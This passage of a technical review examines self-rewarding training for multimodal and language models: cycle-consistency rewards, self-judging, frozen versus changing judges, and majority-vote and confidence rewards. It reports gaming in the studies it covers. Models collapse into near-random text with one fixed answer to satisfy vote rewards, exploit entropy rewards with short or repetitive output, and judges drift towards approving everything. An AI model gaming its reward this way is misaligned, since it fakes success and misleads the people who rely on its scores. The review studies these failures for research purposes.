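Suppose a model draws a viola whenever a prompt mentions a violin, and its understanding branch also calls violas violins. Given the prompt "a violin on a chair", the model draws a viola and then captions the picture "a violin on a chair". The caption matches the prompt exactly, so the cycle reward is high even though the picture is wrong. A cycle reward can only measure whether the two branches use a word in the same way.

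The reward can even favour the mistake. Suppose the prompt asks for a violin, but half the pictures show violins and half show violas. The captioner writes "violin" for 90% of the violas but only 60% of the violins, and calls the other violins "fiddles". Keeping only the pictures captioned "violin" multiplies the odds of a correct picture by 0.6/0.9, so accuracy falls from 50% to 40%.

If only one branch is wrong, the round trip fails and exposes the error. In the earlier experiments that swapped the names of familiar objects, teaching one branch a false name had little effect on the other. Errors that both branches share are therefore more likely to come from data that misled both, such as photographs of violas captioned as violins.

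Self-training can also create shared errors. Mao and colleagues reward the model for answering as the prompt implies, even when the picture is wrong. Before training, Janus drew the right number of objects for only 29% of GenEval's counting prompts, so many of its training pictures for such prompts probably showed the wrong number. For these pictures, a correct count earned less reward than repeating the number in the prompt. After training, Janus's accuracy at counting objects in other models' pictures fell from 92% to 83%, and its own score on GenEval's counting prompts fell to 27%. Its answers about position improved, although many of its training pictures for position prompts were probably wrong too, so misleading rewards can't explain all the changes.

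UniCorn's caption examples carry a similar risk. In one published example, the prompt asks for a glass turtle with red lines on its shell. The judge describes the lines as red and blue but still calls the picture accurate and gives it 10 out of 10. The matching caption example then trains the model to describe the same picture as having red lines.

This makes UniCycle, Fang and colleagues' test of agreement between the branches, hard to interpret. A model draws a picture from a prompt and then answers questions about the picture, such as what colour an object is. The test has 1,401 prompts and 2,968 questions, which a Qwen language model wrote and people checked. Another copy of the Qwen model marks the answers against the prompt and reference answers. The "soft" score is the average mark, and the "hard" score is the share of prompts for which every answer is correct. UniCorn's hard score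 was 46.5, compared with 36.6 for untrained Bagel, 36.1 for Show-o2 and 9.9 for Janus-Pro.

A model can raise its UniCycle score by drawing better or by learning to describe its own pictures in the prompt's words, and the caption examples teach it to do the latter. A second version of UniCorn suggests that the descriptions matter. It was trained on data from Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model, and did about as well as the self-trained version on ordinary drawing tests (74.4 against 73.8 on TIIF, 54 against 55 on WISE), but its UniCycle score was only 40.0. Fang and colleagues take this as evidence that self-play coordinates the two branches better. It could also mean that the self-trained branches share more of each other's errors. Having a different model answer the questions about the same pictures would help separate these explanations.

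Real images reduce this risk. In *Ask, Solve, Generate*, the reference answers describe an existing image, so a drawing that omits a carrot or changes a colour is likely to get different answers. Real images also introduce scenes that the model might never generate on its own. But the solver still names the objects, so if it labels both a violin in the photograph and a viola in the drawing "violin", the answers match. A question about the instrument's size might reveal the difference. The only comparison of picture and words that bypasses the solver is the frozen similarity $\text{sim}(x,y)$, which contributes at most 0.10 to the reward.

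Comparing a photograph with the image generated from its caption would catch a generator that always draws violas, provided the comparison is sensitive enough. It would still miss a model that has swapped the words "violin" and "viola". Such a model captions a photograph of a violin as "viola", then draws a violin from that caption, so the two images match. Anyone who asks the model for a violin still gets a viola. SUDER's likelihoods in both directions would miss the swap too. Correcting the names requires an outside link between pictures and words, such as a human label or another model's judgement.

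### Training each branch on what it finds hard

MATE, short for "mutually adversarial self-training with evolving data", does use another model's judgement. Zhou, Gan and Wang (2026), in *Mutually Adversarial Self-Training with Evolving Data for Unified Multimodal Models*, turn each branch's outputs into tasks for the other. Starting from an image $x$, the understanding branch writes four descriptions. A scoring function $R_U$ rates how well each one fits the image, and those scoring above 0.5 go to the generator, which draws each of them eight times. The method then picks the description with the lowest average result:

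$$y^*=\arg\min_{y:\,R_U(y,x)>0.5}\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\big[R_G(\hat x,y)+0.1\,C(\hat x,x)\big]$$

Here $R_G$ scores how well a new picture $\hat x$ fits the description, and $C$ measures its similarity to the original image. GRPO trains the generator on the eight pictures for that description. The same procedure also runs in reverse, with the generator's pictures as tasks for the understanding branch. Neither branch is trained to make its tasks hard for the other, unlike in self-play against a text judge, where the generator is trained to beat the judge.

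Both scoring functions are a frozen, 7-billion-parameter version of UnifiedReward, an outside model, and $C$ uses features from SigLIP, a network similar to CLIP. The model being trained, Janus-Pro-1B, writes its own tasks but doesn't grade its own work, so MATE is not a self-rewarding method. The outside judge could catch the viola if it knows the difference, but it also makes mistakes of its own.

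MATE raised the average of nine understanding tests from 56.9 to 57.6. It also raised two drawing scores, GenEval from 74.4 to 76.8 and DPG-Bench from 82.1 to 83.8, which brought their average from 78.3 to 80.3. That average still reached 79.5 when Zhou and colleagues kept the original inputs throughout and picked the easiest description or picture instead of the hardest. More than half of the drawing gain therefore came without hard tasks, probably from training against a larger judge. Choosing hard tasks added 0.4 points, and renewing the inputs added another 0.4. Each figure comes from one run, and the researchers call these differences suggestive.

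Removing the 0.5 threshold lowered the drawing average to 79.3. A description can be hard to draw well because it doesn't fit the source image, and training on such mismatches seems to do more harm than training on easy tasks.

### Do the tasks stay useful?

The model can't make templates trivial, because it doesn't control them, but templates also can't adapt as the model improves. UniCorn keeps its prompts varied by regularly changing the examples the proposer sees. It samples prompts already written, has the model evaluate them, and uses the results to prompt the next batch. However, this procedure doesn't reward difficulty, and dropping groups whose best picture scores below 7 removes the prompts the model handles worst. Fang and colleagues say the model is still weak at counting and negation, which they attribute to such tasks being difficult to supervise through self-play. Yet the T2I-CompBench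 counting score rose by 13.1 points, which is another reason to be cautious about that measure.

*Ask, Solve, Generate* rewards difficulty directly, which creates the opposite problem. The token-entropy part of the reward keeps rising with the solver's uncertainty, so a vague question could score well. To prevent this, the proposer's instructions forbid questions about the main subject and require at least two kinds of reasoning and a single exact answer. People therefore still influence the tasks, through instructions instead of labels. The questions became harder over training, as measured by token entropy.

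There is little evidence about what happens over many rounds. UniCorn wrote and graded its data in a single round. Its TIIF score kept improving as the researchers increased the data from 1,000 to 20,000 examples, but that tests a larger batch, not repeated self-training. In *Ask, Solve, Generate*, the drawing rewards rose throughout a run of about 10,000 steps, and saved versions of BLIP3-o with higher rewards also tended to score higher on GenEval, which suggests that the reward still tracked quality during the run. But the small adapters may have helped keep training stable. When Thawkar and colleagues trained all of BLIP3-o's parameters with the same rewards, its GenEval score fell to 83, below where it started.

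SFT failed on Janus in the UniRL experiments. Mao and colleagues suspect that training Janus on its own early mistakes made those mistakes more frequent in the pictures it generated next, until the model collapsed.

MATE ran for five epochs. The first used real images as inputs, and each later epoch used the hardest outputs of the one before. Each later output had to fit the input it came from but not the original image, so small changes could add up. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues had the trained model describe and redraw 32 unseen images eight times in a row. The final pictures scored 0.824 for similarity to the originals, against 0.779 for the untrained model. Similarity was measured with SigLIP, which was also part of the training reward.

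| System | Who writes the tasks | Who scores | What comes from outside | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniRL | A program, from templates | Keyword matching on the model's own answers | Templates, answers and object names, but no images | One continuous run of 1,000 to 5,000 steps |
| UniCorn | The model, in ten set categories | The model, with marks from 0 to 10 | Category rules and marking instructions, but no images | One |
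| *Ask, Solve, Generate* | The model, from real images | The model's solver, plus frozen similarity measures | 10,000 unlabelled images and detailed instructions | One continuous run of about 10,000 steps |
| MATE | The model, from its own outputs after the first epoch | UnifiedReward, plus SigLIP similarity | 5,000 images and 5,000 texts to start, and both scoring models | Five epochs |

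## Does training the generator also change the judge?

When the generator and judge share parameters, training the generator can make the judge better or worse. When Han and colleagues trained Janus-Pro only to generate images, its judgments of images mostly improved. But in experiments with language models, some judges got worse over successive rounds of training, and so did the answers.

### Better verdicts on old pictures

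Han and colleagues had Janus-Pro judge the same pictures, all drawn by the untrained model, before and after training. For the pictures where the verdict changed, they counted how often the new verdict agreed with Qwen2.5-VL-72B. They call this share the win rate, and 50% means that the new judge is no better or worse than the old one.

After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the win rate was above 50% on five of the six subtasks of T2I-CompBench++. On spatial relations it was only 26.67%, so most of the changed verdicts there were wrong. The percentages also show how few verdicts may have changed:

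| Subtask | Win rate | Smallest counts that give this percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Texture | 65.22% | 15 of 23 |
| Shape | 53.85% | 7 of 13 |
| Colour | 54.62% | 65 of 119 |
| Non-spatial relations | 75.00% | 3 of 4 |
| Complex prompts | 75.00% | 3 of 4 |
| Spatial relations | 26.67% | 4 of 15 |

If the real counts are close to these, no single row is strong evidence. Coin tosses would match Qwen on at least 15 of 23 pictures about 10% of the time, and on at most four of 15 about 6% of the time. The overall win rate of 58.39% is an unweighted average of the six rows, so the four verdicts on complex prompts count as much as the 119 on colour. Pooling the smallest counts gives 97 of 178, or 54%.

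The average win rate was also above 50% in related runs, at 61.13% when training returned to the discarded prompts and 55.62% with direct preference optimisation (DPO). T2I-R1, which learned from outside models' scores, also reached 55.67%, so better judging doesn't seem to depend on self-reward. When Han and colleagues also trained the layers that connect images to the language model, the average fell to 51.42% and the win rate on colour to 22.73%.

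About 80% of Janus-Pro's corrected verdicts were false positives, wrong pictures that the untrained model had accepted. Catching these errors is valuable because they put bad pictures into the training set. But a judge that had only become stricter could produce the same pattern. Suppose 60% of the pictures that the old judge accepted were wrong. If the new judge rejected some of them at random, it would have a win rate of 60%, and every verdict it corrected would have been a false positive, even though it couldn't tell good pictures from bad ones. Comparing how often the new judge rejects right and wrong pictures would show whether it can tell them apart or is only stricter.

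### How one update moves both branches

Suppose the model drew four carrots when asked for three, and judged the picture correct. Training then makes a correct picture more likely for a similar prompt, which leaves less probability for the picture with four carrots. If the understanding branch changes in the same direction, "three carrots" also becomes a less likely description of that picture, so the judge is more likely to reject it.

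Han and colleagues put this into a formula. Let $x_0$ be the old picture and $y_0$ its prompt, and let $x_u$ and $y_u$ be a picture and prompt used for training. At each image token $k$, the vector $d_k$ is the difference between the token that is there and the model's predicted probabilities. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the log-probability of drawing the old picture by

$$\Delta G(x_0\mid y_0)\approx\eta\sum_{k,r}d_k(x_0\mid y_0)^{\top}K_{k,r}\,d_r(x_u\mid y_u),\qquad K_{k,r}=\nabla_\theta z_k^{0}\,(\nabla_\theta z_r^{u})^{\top}$$

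Here $z_k^0$ and $z_r^u$ are the raw scores that the model turns into token probabilities for the old picture and the training picture. $K$ is the empirical neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a small parameter change made for one example shifts the model's output on another. If the two outputs depend on entirely separate parameters, $K$ is zero.

To get from drawing to judging, the derivation uses Bayes' rule and treats all prompts as equally common. The log-probability of the prompt given the picture then changes by

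$$\Delta U(y_0\mid x_0)\approx\sum_{i\neq0}w_i\big[\Delta G(x_0\mid y_0)-\Delta G(x_0\mid y_i)\big]$$

where $w_i$ is the probability that the picture belongs to a rival prompt $y_i$. The same $\Delta G$ appears in both formulas, which is why Han and colleagues speak of a shared kernel. The judge's belief in a prompt falls if training reduces the picture's probability more for that prompt than for its rivals. For example, suppose the model gives "three carrots" a 40% chance of being the prompt for the four-carrot picture. If training lowers the picture's log-probability by 0.5 for that prompt and by 0.1 for the rivals, the 40% falls to about 31%.

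The effect should be strongest when a training prompt closely resembles the old one. The false positives that Janus-Pro learned to catch did have close matches in the training data, with an average text similarity of about 0.8 out of 1. The wrong pictures also became less likely for their prompts after training.

This supports the account but doesn't confirm it. Han and colleagues used the similarity of the prompts and of the pictures as a stand-in for the kernel, which they did not compute. They also inferred the change in $U$ from the change in $G$. Measuring the change in $U$ directly should be easy, since Pan and colleagues' reward comes from the same quantity, the probability of the prompt given the picture.

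The use of Bayes' rule is a bigger problem. The rule links the two branches only if both follow from one consistent set of probabilities for pictures and texts. This is doubtful, because unified models often reject their own pictures, and swapping the names of familiar objects in one branch hardly affected the other. The derivation therefore assumes much of the link it is meant to explain. It does show why the branches could change together, but it has no term for whether the training picture is right. If the judge has wrongly accepted a picture of four carrots, training on it can strengthen the mistake in both branches.

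### Scores on ordinary image questions

Standard tests of image understanding show little change after training on self-rewarded pictures:

| Test | Janus-Pro, SFT on its own verdicts | X-Omni, GvU | Bagel, SRUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE (is this object in the picture?) | 89.04 → 88.45 | 86.1 → 86.3 | – |
| GQA (objects and their relations) | 56.02 → 56.12 | 61.9 → 61.7 | – |
| MMBench (mixed skills) | 76.23 → 76.97 | 73.9 → 73.5 | 85.0 → 84.8 |
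| SEED (mixed skills) | 70.09 → 70.44 | 74.5 → 73.9 | – |
| MMMU (exam questions) | 32.86 → 35.24 | – | 55.3 → 55.2 |
| DocVQA (reading documents) | – | 89.1 → 88.4 | – |
| MathVista (maths with pictures) | – | – | 73.1 → 73.0 |
| MMVP (easily confused images) | – | – | 69.3 → 70.0 |

Han and colleagues describe Janus-Pro as consistently better after training, but its POPE score fell after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Of the tests in the table, POPE is the most similar to the judge's task of checking a picture against a description.

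Pan and colleagues report clearer gains on parts of MMT-Bench, including 5.06 points on visual illusions and 5.0 on visual commonsense. These gains may come from very few questions, since the published percentages fit a rise from 36 to 40 correct answers out of 79 on illusions and from 14 to 15 out of 20 on commonsense. The overall MMT-Bench score rose by only 0.16 points, and the researchers call the gains in understanding modest.

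Bagel's score fell most on the cognition part of MME, from 701 to 677. The control model that trained on the same pictures without rewards did slightly worse than SRUM on every test Jin and colleagues report except the two parts of MME, so the rewards may have limited the side effects of training. Changes in the judge couldn't affect this run, because the original judge had scored all the pictures before training began.

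In a more severe case, Bagel lost most of its score on the perception part of MME when Fang and colleagues trained it only on its best pictures. If the damaged branch had then judged the second round, its labels would have been far worse.

### How reliable are the model's own labels?

The most direct study of this risk uses language models. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, define self-reward fidelity as the agreement between the model's own scores and those of an oracle. With both scores between 0 and 1,

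$$F(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y,\;x\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid y)}\big[1-|o(x,y)-s_\theta(x,y)|\big]$$

where $o$ is the oracle's score and $s_\theta$ is the model's. For yes-or-no verdicts, fidelity is simply the share on which they agree. The outputs come from the current model, so fidelity can change even if the judge doesn't.

The main experiments use questions from SafeRLHF, including some requests for harmful help. The model writes five answers to each question and judges whether each is safe. DPO then trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and the process runs for three rounds. GPT-5 is the oracle, and answer quality is the share of answers it accepts.

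Like any plain accuracy figure, fidelity can be high even when a judge can't tell safe answers from unsafe ones. Llama-3.1-8B started with 89.9% safe answers and a fidelity of 84.8%, but a judge that called every answer safe would have scored 89.9%. A fidelity of 84.8% could come from a very useful judge that accepts 85% of safe answers and 17% of unsafe ones, or from a slightly harmful judge that accepts 94% of safe answers and all the unsafe ones. Fidelity is therefore a better guide to changes within one experiment than to the quality of a judge.

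To see how much the labels matter, Zhu and colleagues flipped a random share of the correct first-round labels in some runs and corrected a share of the wrong ones in others. With its own labels unchanged, Llama-3.1-8B's share of safe answers rose from 89.9% to 92.2% over three rounds. With the largest share of corrections, it reached 95.6%. Flipping 5% of the correct labels lowered the initial fidelity to 80.6% and left a gain of only 0.3 points. The model lost 6.1 points when fidelity was 76.3% and 13.3 points when it was 72.1%. When fidelity was only 17.0%, so that most labels were wrong, the share of safe answers fell to 11.6%.

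The change from gain to loss therefore happened within a narrow range of fidelity, but that range doesn't hold in every case. Qwen-3-4B started with 78.5% fidelity on ARC, a set of science questions, and still improved slightly. Random flips also differ from a real judge's errors, which tend to recur on the same kinds of answers.

Ordinary training can fail even when no errors are added. Llama-3.2-3B started with a fidelity of 71.8%, and three rounds of Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding method cut its share of safe answers from 88.6% to 45.4%. With CREAM, which discounts unstable preferences, the share fell more slowly, to 56.4%. The three other models improved. One of them, Qwen-3-4B, is only slightly larger than Llama-3.2-3B, so size alone doesn't explain the failure.

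Llama-3.2-3B's fidelity fell to 44.4%, almost the same as its share of safe answers. A judge that approved nearly everything would produce this match, because it would be right about as often as the answers were safe. If that happened, the loop had lost the signal it needed to recover.

### What a frozen judge prevents

Bad labels would harm the generator even if the judge never changed. To separate this harm from the effect of a changing judge, Zhu and colleagues ran each experiment on Llama-3.1-8B in two versions. Both had the same first round, including the flipped labels. In later rounds, one version used the newly trained model as its judge and the other used the original model. Both kept training the generator on new answers.

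The table shows the change in the share of safe answers, in percentage points. Each first-round figure is the published total minus the later change.

| Initial fidelity | First round | Later rounds, changing judge | Later rounds, frozen judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | +1.9 | −1.6 | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| 76.3% | +1.1 | −7.2 | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| 72.1% | −0.5 | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 17.0% | −29.5 | −48.8 | −6.0 |

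At a fidelity of 76.3%, the first round of training improved the model's answers but made it a worse judge, which a check of answer quality alone would have missed. Answer quality fell once the model began to label its own data. With the original judge, the model kept almost all of its first-round gain.

This is strong evidence that a changing judge can amplify early errors, but weaker evidence for freezing a judge that is already poor. The flipped labels were used only in the first round, so the frozen judge returned to its normal fidelity afterwards. Llama-3.2-3B's original judge was much less reliable, and freezing it would have preserved its errors. Freezing the judge also did little to repair the damage. Even at the lowest fidelity, where there was most to regain, the model lost another six points.

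### Why a step can help or harm the judge

Zhu and colleagues explain the two outcomes with two propositions about a single training step. Let $L_A$ be the loss for answer quality and $L_F$ a loss that falls as the model's verdicts agree more with the oracle's. A small step that reduces $L_A$ changes $L_F$ by about

$$\Delta L_F\approx-\eta\,\nabla L_F\cdot\nabla L_A$$

The first proposition is that if the two gradients are aligned, so that their product is positive, a small enough step improves both the answers and the judge. Unreliable labels replace $L_A$ with a corrupted loss $\tilde L_A$. The second proposition covers the case where the corrupted gradient opposes the judge's, with

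$$\nabla L_F\cdot\nabla\tilde L_A\le-\gamma$$

for some positive $\gamma$. Any step size below $2\gamma/(\beta_F\|\nabla\tilde L_A\|^2)$ then makes the judge worse, where $\beta_F$ limits how quickly the gradient of $L_F$ can change.

If $\nabla L_F=(1,0)$ and the gradient for answer quality is $(0.6,0.8)$, their dot product is 0.6, and a step of size 0.01 lowers the judge's loss by about 0.006. If bad labels change the answer-quality gradient to $(-0.2,0.8)$, the dot product is −0.2, and a step of the same size raises the loss by about 0.002.

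Like the kernel formula, this calculation traces the effect of one gradient on another output. The propositions are correct, but they follow almost directly from the definition of a gradient. It is harder to determine when bad labels make the gradients oppose each other. Low fidelity doesn't guarantee opposing gradients, because many wrong labels may weaken the useful gradient without reversing it.

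The propositions also use a fixed batch of answers, so they leave out how training changes the answers the judge sees next. A proof of collapse over many rounds would need to show how a loss of fidelity in one round corrupts the gradient in the next, and how these losses build up. Zhu and colleagues leave this to future work, so for now the evidence for repeated amplification comes from the experiments.

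### Protecting the verdicts during training

If some parameter changes shift the verdicts, training can reduce those changes and keep the rest. Zhu and colleagues call their version of this Projection Decoupling Defense. Before training, they pick 16 questions and have the model answer them. For each pair, they calculate a verdict score:

$$\ell_i(\theta)=\log p_\theta(\text{safe}\mid x_i,y_i)-\log p_\theta(\text{unsafe}\mid x_i,y_i)$$

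At the start of every round, they find the directions in parameter space that change these 16 scores. The columns of a matrix $Q$ span those directions. Each proposed parameter update $\Delta$ then becomes

$$\hat\Delta=\Delta-\alpha\,QQ^{\top}\Delta$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, the expected change in the scores is half as large. For example, in a model with two parameters where only the first affects the verdicts, an update of $(0.4,0.3)$ would become $(0.2,0.3)$. The method needs no oracle labels, but it doesn't distinguish changes that would make the judge better from changes that would make it worse.

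The protection made a large difference to Llama-3.2-3B. After three ordinary rounds, 84.4% of its answers were safe, compared with 45.4% without protection. But it had started at 88.6%, so it would have been better not to train it. The other three models finished 0.2 to 0.3 points lower with protection than without it.

That small drop reflects some lost learning. Zhu and colleagues used separate oracle labels to examine what the method removed from Llama-3.1-8B's updates in the third round. Measured by squared size, 45.2% of the removed part would have improved the judge, 40.1% would have harmed it, and the rest had an unclear effect. Removing the sensitive part completely, with $\alpha=1$, lowered performance by 1.7 points. The method adds only about 2.4% to the time per round and 4.2 GB of GPU memory, but it raises ordinary memory use from about 2 GB to 15 GB.

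### Freeze the judge or let it change?

In ordinary training of Llama-3.1-8B, all three approaches worked:

| Judge | Safe answers after three rounds | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with the generator | 92.2% | 91.1% |
| Changes, with protected verdicts | 91.9% | 89.9% |
| Frozen | 91.5% | 84.8% |

Letting the judge change gained 0.7 points over freezing it. That gain is small compared with the 7.2 points lost after a first round with moderately worse labels, so freezing the judge seems the safer default when the initial judge is fairly reliable.

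The changing judge's higher fidelity is weaker evidence than it seems because the answers also became safer. By the end, a judge that approved everything would have had a fidelity of 92.2%. The changing judge may have improved or become more lenient. Scoring the same answers with both the old and new judges, as Han and colleagues did with pictures, would help distinguish these explanations.

A judge that changes during training is more useful when the original judge can't handle part of the task. Janus-Pro recovered more of its discarded prompts when both its generator and its judge had improved than when only the generator had, though a judge that had just become more lenient would also recover more.

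A compromise is to keep the judge fixed within a round and replace it only if the new one does better on a small labelled sample. In one test by Zhu and colleagues, estimates of fidelity had a standard deviation of 1.1 points with 256 oracle labels and 3.0 points with 32. A sample of 32 would be enough to detect a collapse, but could miss the start of a decline. The check should also count mistakes on good and bad outputs separately, because a lenient judge can have high fidelity. Relying on this sample gives up a little of the independence from outside labels that makes self-reward attractive.

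The judge is easy to freeze in BLIP3-o because the understanding branch can stay fixed while the drawing component trains. A model that uses the same parameters for understanding and generation normally needs a second copy to act as judge. Low-rank adapters, which Pan and colleagues used for GvU, remove the need for a copy because switching them off restores the original model. The average reward of their weaker X-Omni model rose from 0.018 to 0.038 during training. Scoring the final pictures with the adapters off would show how much of that rise came from changes in the pictures and how much from changes in the judge.

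## Do rewards based on the model's own confidence keep working?

Some self-rewards are based on the model's confidence instead of a verdict or grade. They reward outputs to which the model assigned high probability, or outputs with the same final answer as most of its other attempts. Both rewards help only while the model's most likely answer tends to be right, and in most long training runs they eventually do harm. Because these rewards are simple, researchers can calculate where training leads, which is much harder with written grades. Nearly all of this work is on language models solving maths problems.

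### Why confidence grows by itself

With a reward $R$ and a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best solution is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{R/\beta}$. If the reward is the log-probability of the output, this becomes

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(x\mid y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(x\mid y)\,e^{\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(x\mid y)/\beta}=\pi_{\text{ref}}(x\mid y)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

With $\beta=1$, training squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to one. If a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the squares are 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to 0.69 and 0.31. If the new model supplies the reward and the reference for the next round, the probabilities become 0.84 and 0.16, then 0.96 and 0.04. This sharpening doesn't depend on which answer is right, so accuracy rises from 60% to 96% if the first answer is right and falls from 40% to 4% if the second is.

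A majority vote gives a reward of 1 to every output that reaches the most common final answer and 0 to the rest. The best solution then multiplies the odds of the most common answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. This has the same form as the odds rule for a separate judge, except that the multiplier favours popular answers instead of right ones.

| Round | Log-probability under the current model | Log-probability under the original model | Majority vote |
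|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The middle column shows results when the model that supplies the reward is frozen but the reference is updated each round. Freezing the model slows the sharpening but doesn't change the end result.

Log-probability and majority voting can favour different answers, because log-probability scores a complete text and a vote counts only final answers. Suppose six different solutions, each with a probability of 0.1, reach the right answer, and two others, each with a probability of 0.2, reach the same wrong answer. The right answer wins the vote by 60% to 40%. Squaring the solutions' probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises the wrong answer's share to 57% after one round and 84% after two.

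Votes can also go wrong by chance. If a model gives one answer with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4, the first answer loses an eight-sample vote 17% of the time and ties 23% of the time. So the model's most likely answer can change early in training, before the model has become confident.

### What the theorems say about correctness

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, analyse sharpening with log-probability under the original model as the reward. Let $x^*(y)$ be the output that the original model considers most likely for prompt $y$. They call a trained model $\hat\pi$ $(\epsilon,\delta)$-sharpened if

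$$P_y\big[\hat\pi(x^*(y)\mid y)\ge 1-\delta\big]\ge 1-\epsilon$$

With $\epsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.1$, the trained model must give the original model's most likely text a probability of at least 90% on at least 95% of prompts. Training helps because this text can be hard to find with the original model. Searching all possible texts for the most likely one is computationally hard in the worst case, and choosing the most likely token at each step (greedy decoding) can miss it. Once training gives the text more than half of the probability, greedy decoding always finds it.

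The amount of sampling needed depends on how often the favourite turns up:

$$C=\mathbb{E}_y\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi(x^*(y)\mid y)}\right]$$

If the favourite has probability 0.5 on half the prompts and 0.001 on the other half, $C$ is 501, almost entirely because of the second half. Huang and colleagues prove that fine-tuning on the most likely of several samples reaches the target with a total number of samples proportional to $C/(\delta\epsilon^2)$, ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the model class. In the worst case, no method that draws a fixed number of samples per prompt can avoid the factor $C/\epsilon^2$. The proof assumes that the model class can represent the selected outputs. A version based on direct preference optimisation (DPO) also needs a margin between the favourite and the runner-up.

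None of this guarantees a correct answer, since the target is whatever answer the original model rates most likely. Huang and colleagues tested whether more likely answers are better. They sampled 50 answers per question from seven models on six sets of questions and kept the most likely answer to each question. This beat a single random sample in every combination of model and task, but it didn't always beat greedy decoding. More samples sometimes made the results worse, either because the model was weak at the task or because the most likely answers were short and had little reasoning. Fine-tuning Phi-3.5-Mini on its most likely answers gave relative improvements over greedy decoding of about 19% on MATH and 2% on GSM8K. These figures come from the best saved version of each run, so they don't show what longer training would do.

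*Why Self-Rewarding Works* extends the analysis to $T$ rounds, with the reward in each round equal to the log-probability under the current model. With $n$ pairs of outputs per round, and leaving out logarithmic factors,

$$P_y\big[\pi_T(x_T^*(y)\mid y)\le 1-\delta\big]\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}}+q^{\,T-1}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right),\qquad q=(1+\sqrt{nc})^{-1/2}$$

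Here $\kappa_0$ is $C$ for the initial model, $c$ is the lowest probability of any favourite in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a favourite and its runner-up. The bound falls as $1/\sqrt n$, so quadrupling the number of pairs halves it. The term with $\kappa_0$ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and the paper gives this as the reason self-rewarding overcomes a poor start.

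That explanation is weaker than it looks. The definition of $c$ includes the initial model, so $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$, and the shrinking term starts no larger than the term beside it. By this bound, further rounds improve on a single round by at most a factor of two, however many there are. The theorem also concerns $x_T^*$, the final model's favourite, which may differ from the initial model's. A model could therefore satisfy the theorem perfectly by giving the same answer to every question with complete confidence.

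A third approach describes the training curve directly. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, let $U_s$ be the model's average uncertainty about an answer it samples, and $U_v$ its uncertainty about the best of several answers, chosen by its own scores and likelihoods. Uncertainty here means negative log-probability. They assume that the gap $G=U_s-U_v$ drives both quantities down:

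$$\frac{dU_s}{dt}=-a_s(kG-b),\qquad\frac{dU_v}{dt}=-a_v(kG-b),\qquad a_s>a_v$$

The gap then shrinks exponentially towards $b/k$, which may not be zero. With $a_s=2$, $a_v=1$ and $b=0$, uncertainties that start at 10 and 6 both end at 2.

Curves of this shape closely fit ten epochs of training on Phi and Llama models. Accuracy also rose, with Phi-4-mini going from 30.3% to 45.1% on the MATH problems it trained on. But the equations don't include accuracy, and uncertainty would also fall if a model became sure of wrong answers. Sun and colleagues assume that both capabilities improve, so their equations can describe levelling off but not collapse.

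### Accuracy rises, then falls

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes among 32 answers to each problem. They used three collections of problems and tested the model on separate competition problems. With either 12,000 MATH problems or 919 past AIME problems, the model's peak accuracy was about the same as when it trained on the true answers.

The third collection, DAPO, has 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy at first rose as fast as it did when training with true answers, and peaked after 400 to 600 steps. It then collapsed, just as the self-reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the question. This maximizes a reward based on majority vote, because identical answers always agree. Training on MATH for more than two epochs ended in a similar collapse.

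Each step used 16 problems, so the model had trained on at most about 55% of the DAPO problems when its accuracy peaked. Repeatedly sharpening its answers to individual problems therefore can't be the whole explanation. Training on one problem must also have changed its answers to others.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tested whether a different reward or better settings would prevent the fall. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five rewards:

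| Reward | What scores highly | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The most common final answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token predictions far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high product of token probabilities | Very short answers |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability per token | Repetitive text |
| Token-level entropy | Low uncertainty at each token | Repetitive text |

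The last three failures follow from the formulas. Every extra token lowers a product of probabilities, so the probability reward favours short answers. An average doesn't penalise length, and a model can raise it by adding predictable, repetitive tokens.

He et al. also varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of samples. Nearly all settings eventually made the model worse. Even with the most stable combination, the majority-vote run collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

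They also give a theorem for majority voting, in which the probability of the most popular answer converges to 1 if that answer never changes and its probability rises at every step. In the limit, the remaining probability shrinks by a factor of $e^{-1/\beta}$ per round. This rate assumes that each round trains all the way to its optimum, so real training, which takes one gradient step per round, is slower. The convergence also needs a stronger assumption about the size of the steps, because a probability can keep rising without approaching 1.

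He et al. showed the sharpening more directly by training the model separately on each of 25 MATH problems, with trajectory-level entropy as the reward. In 22 cases, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred. In the other three, its preferred answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

Training on six problems where the model's preferred answer was mostly wrong still corrected its answers to two other problems. He et al. take this as evidence that sharpening can generalise usefully even from wrong answers. However, those two problems had also gone from wrong to right in the first experiment, so the model was already inclined to correct them. Randomly chosen problems would be a fairer test.

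### Why small sets of problems are safer

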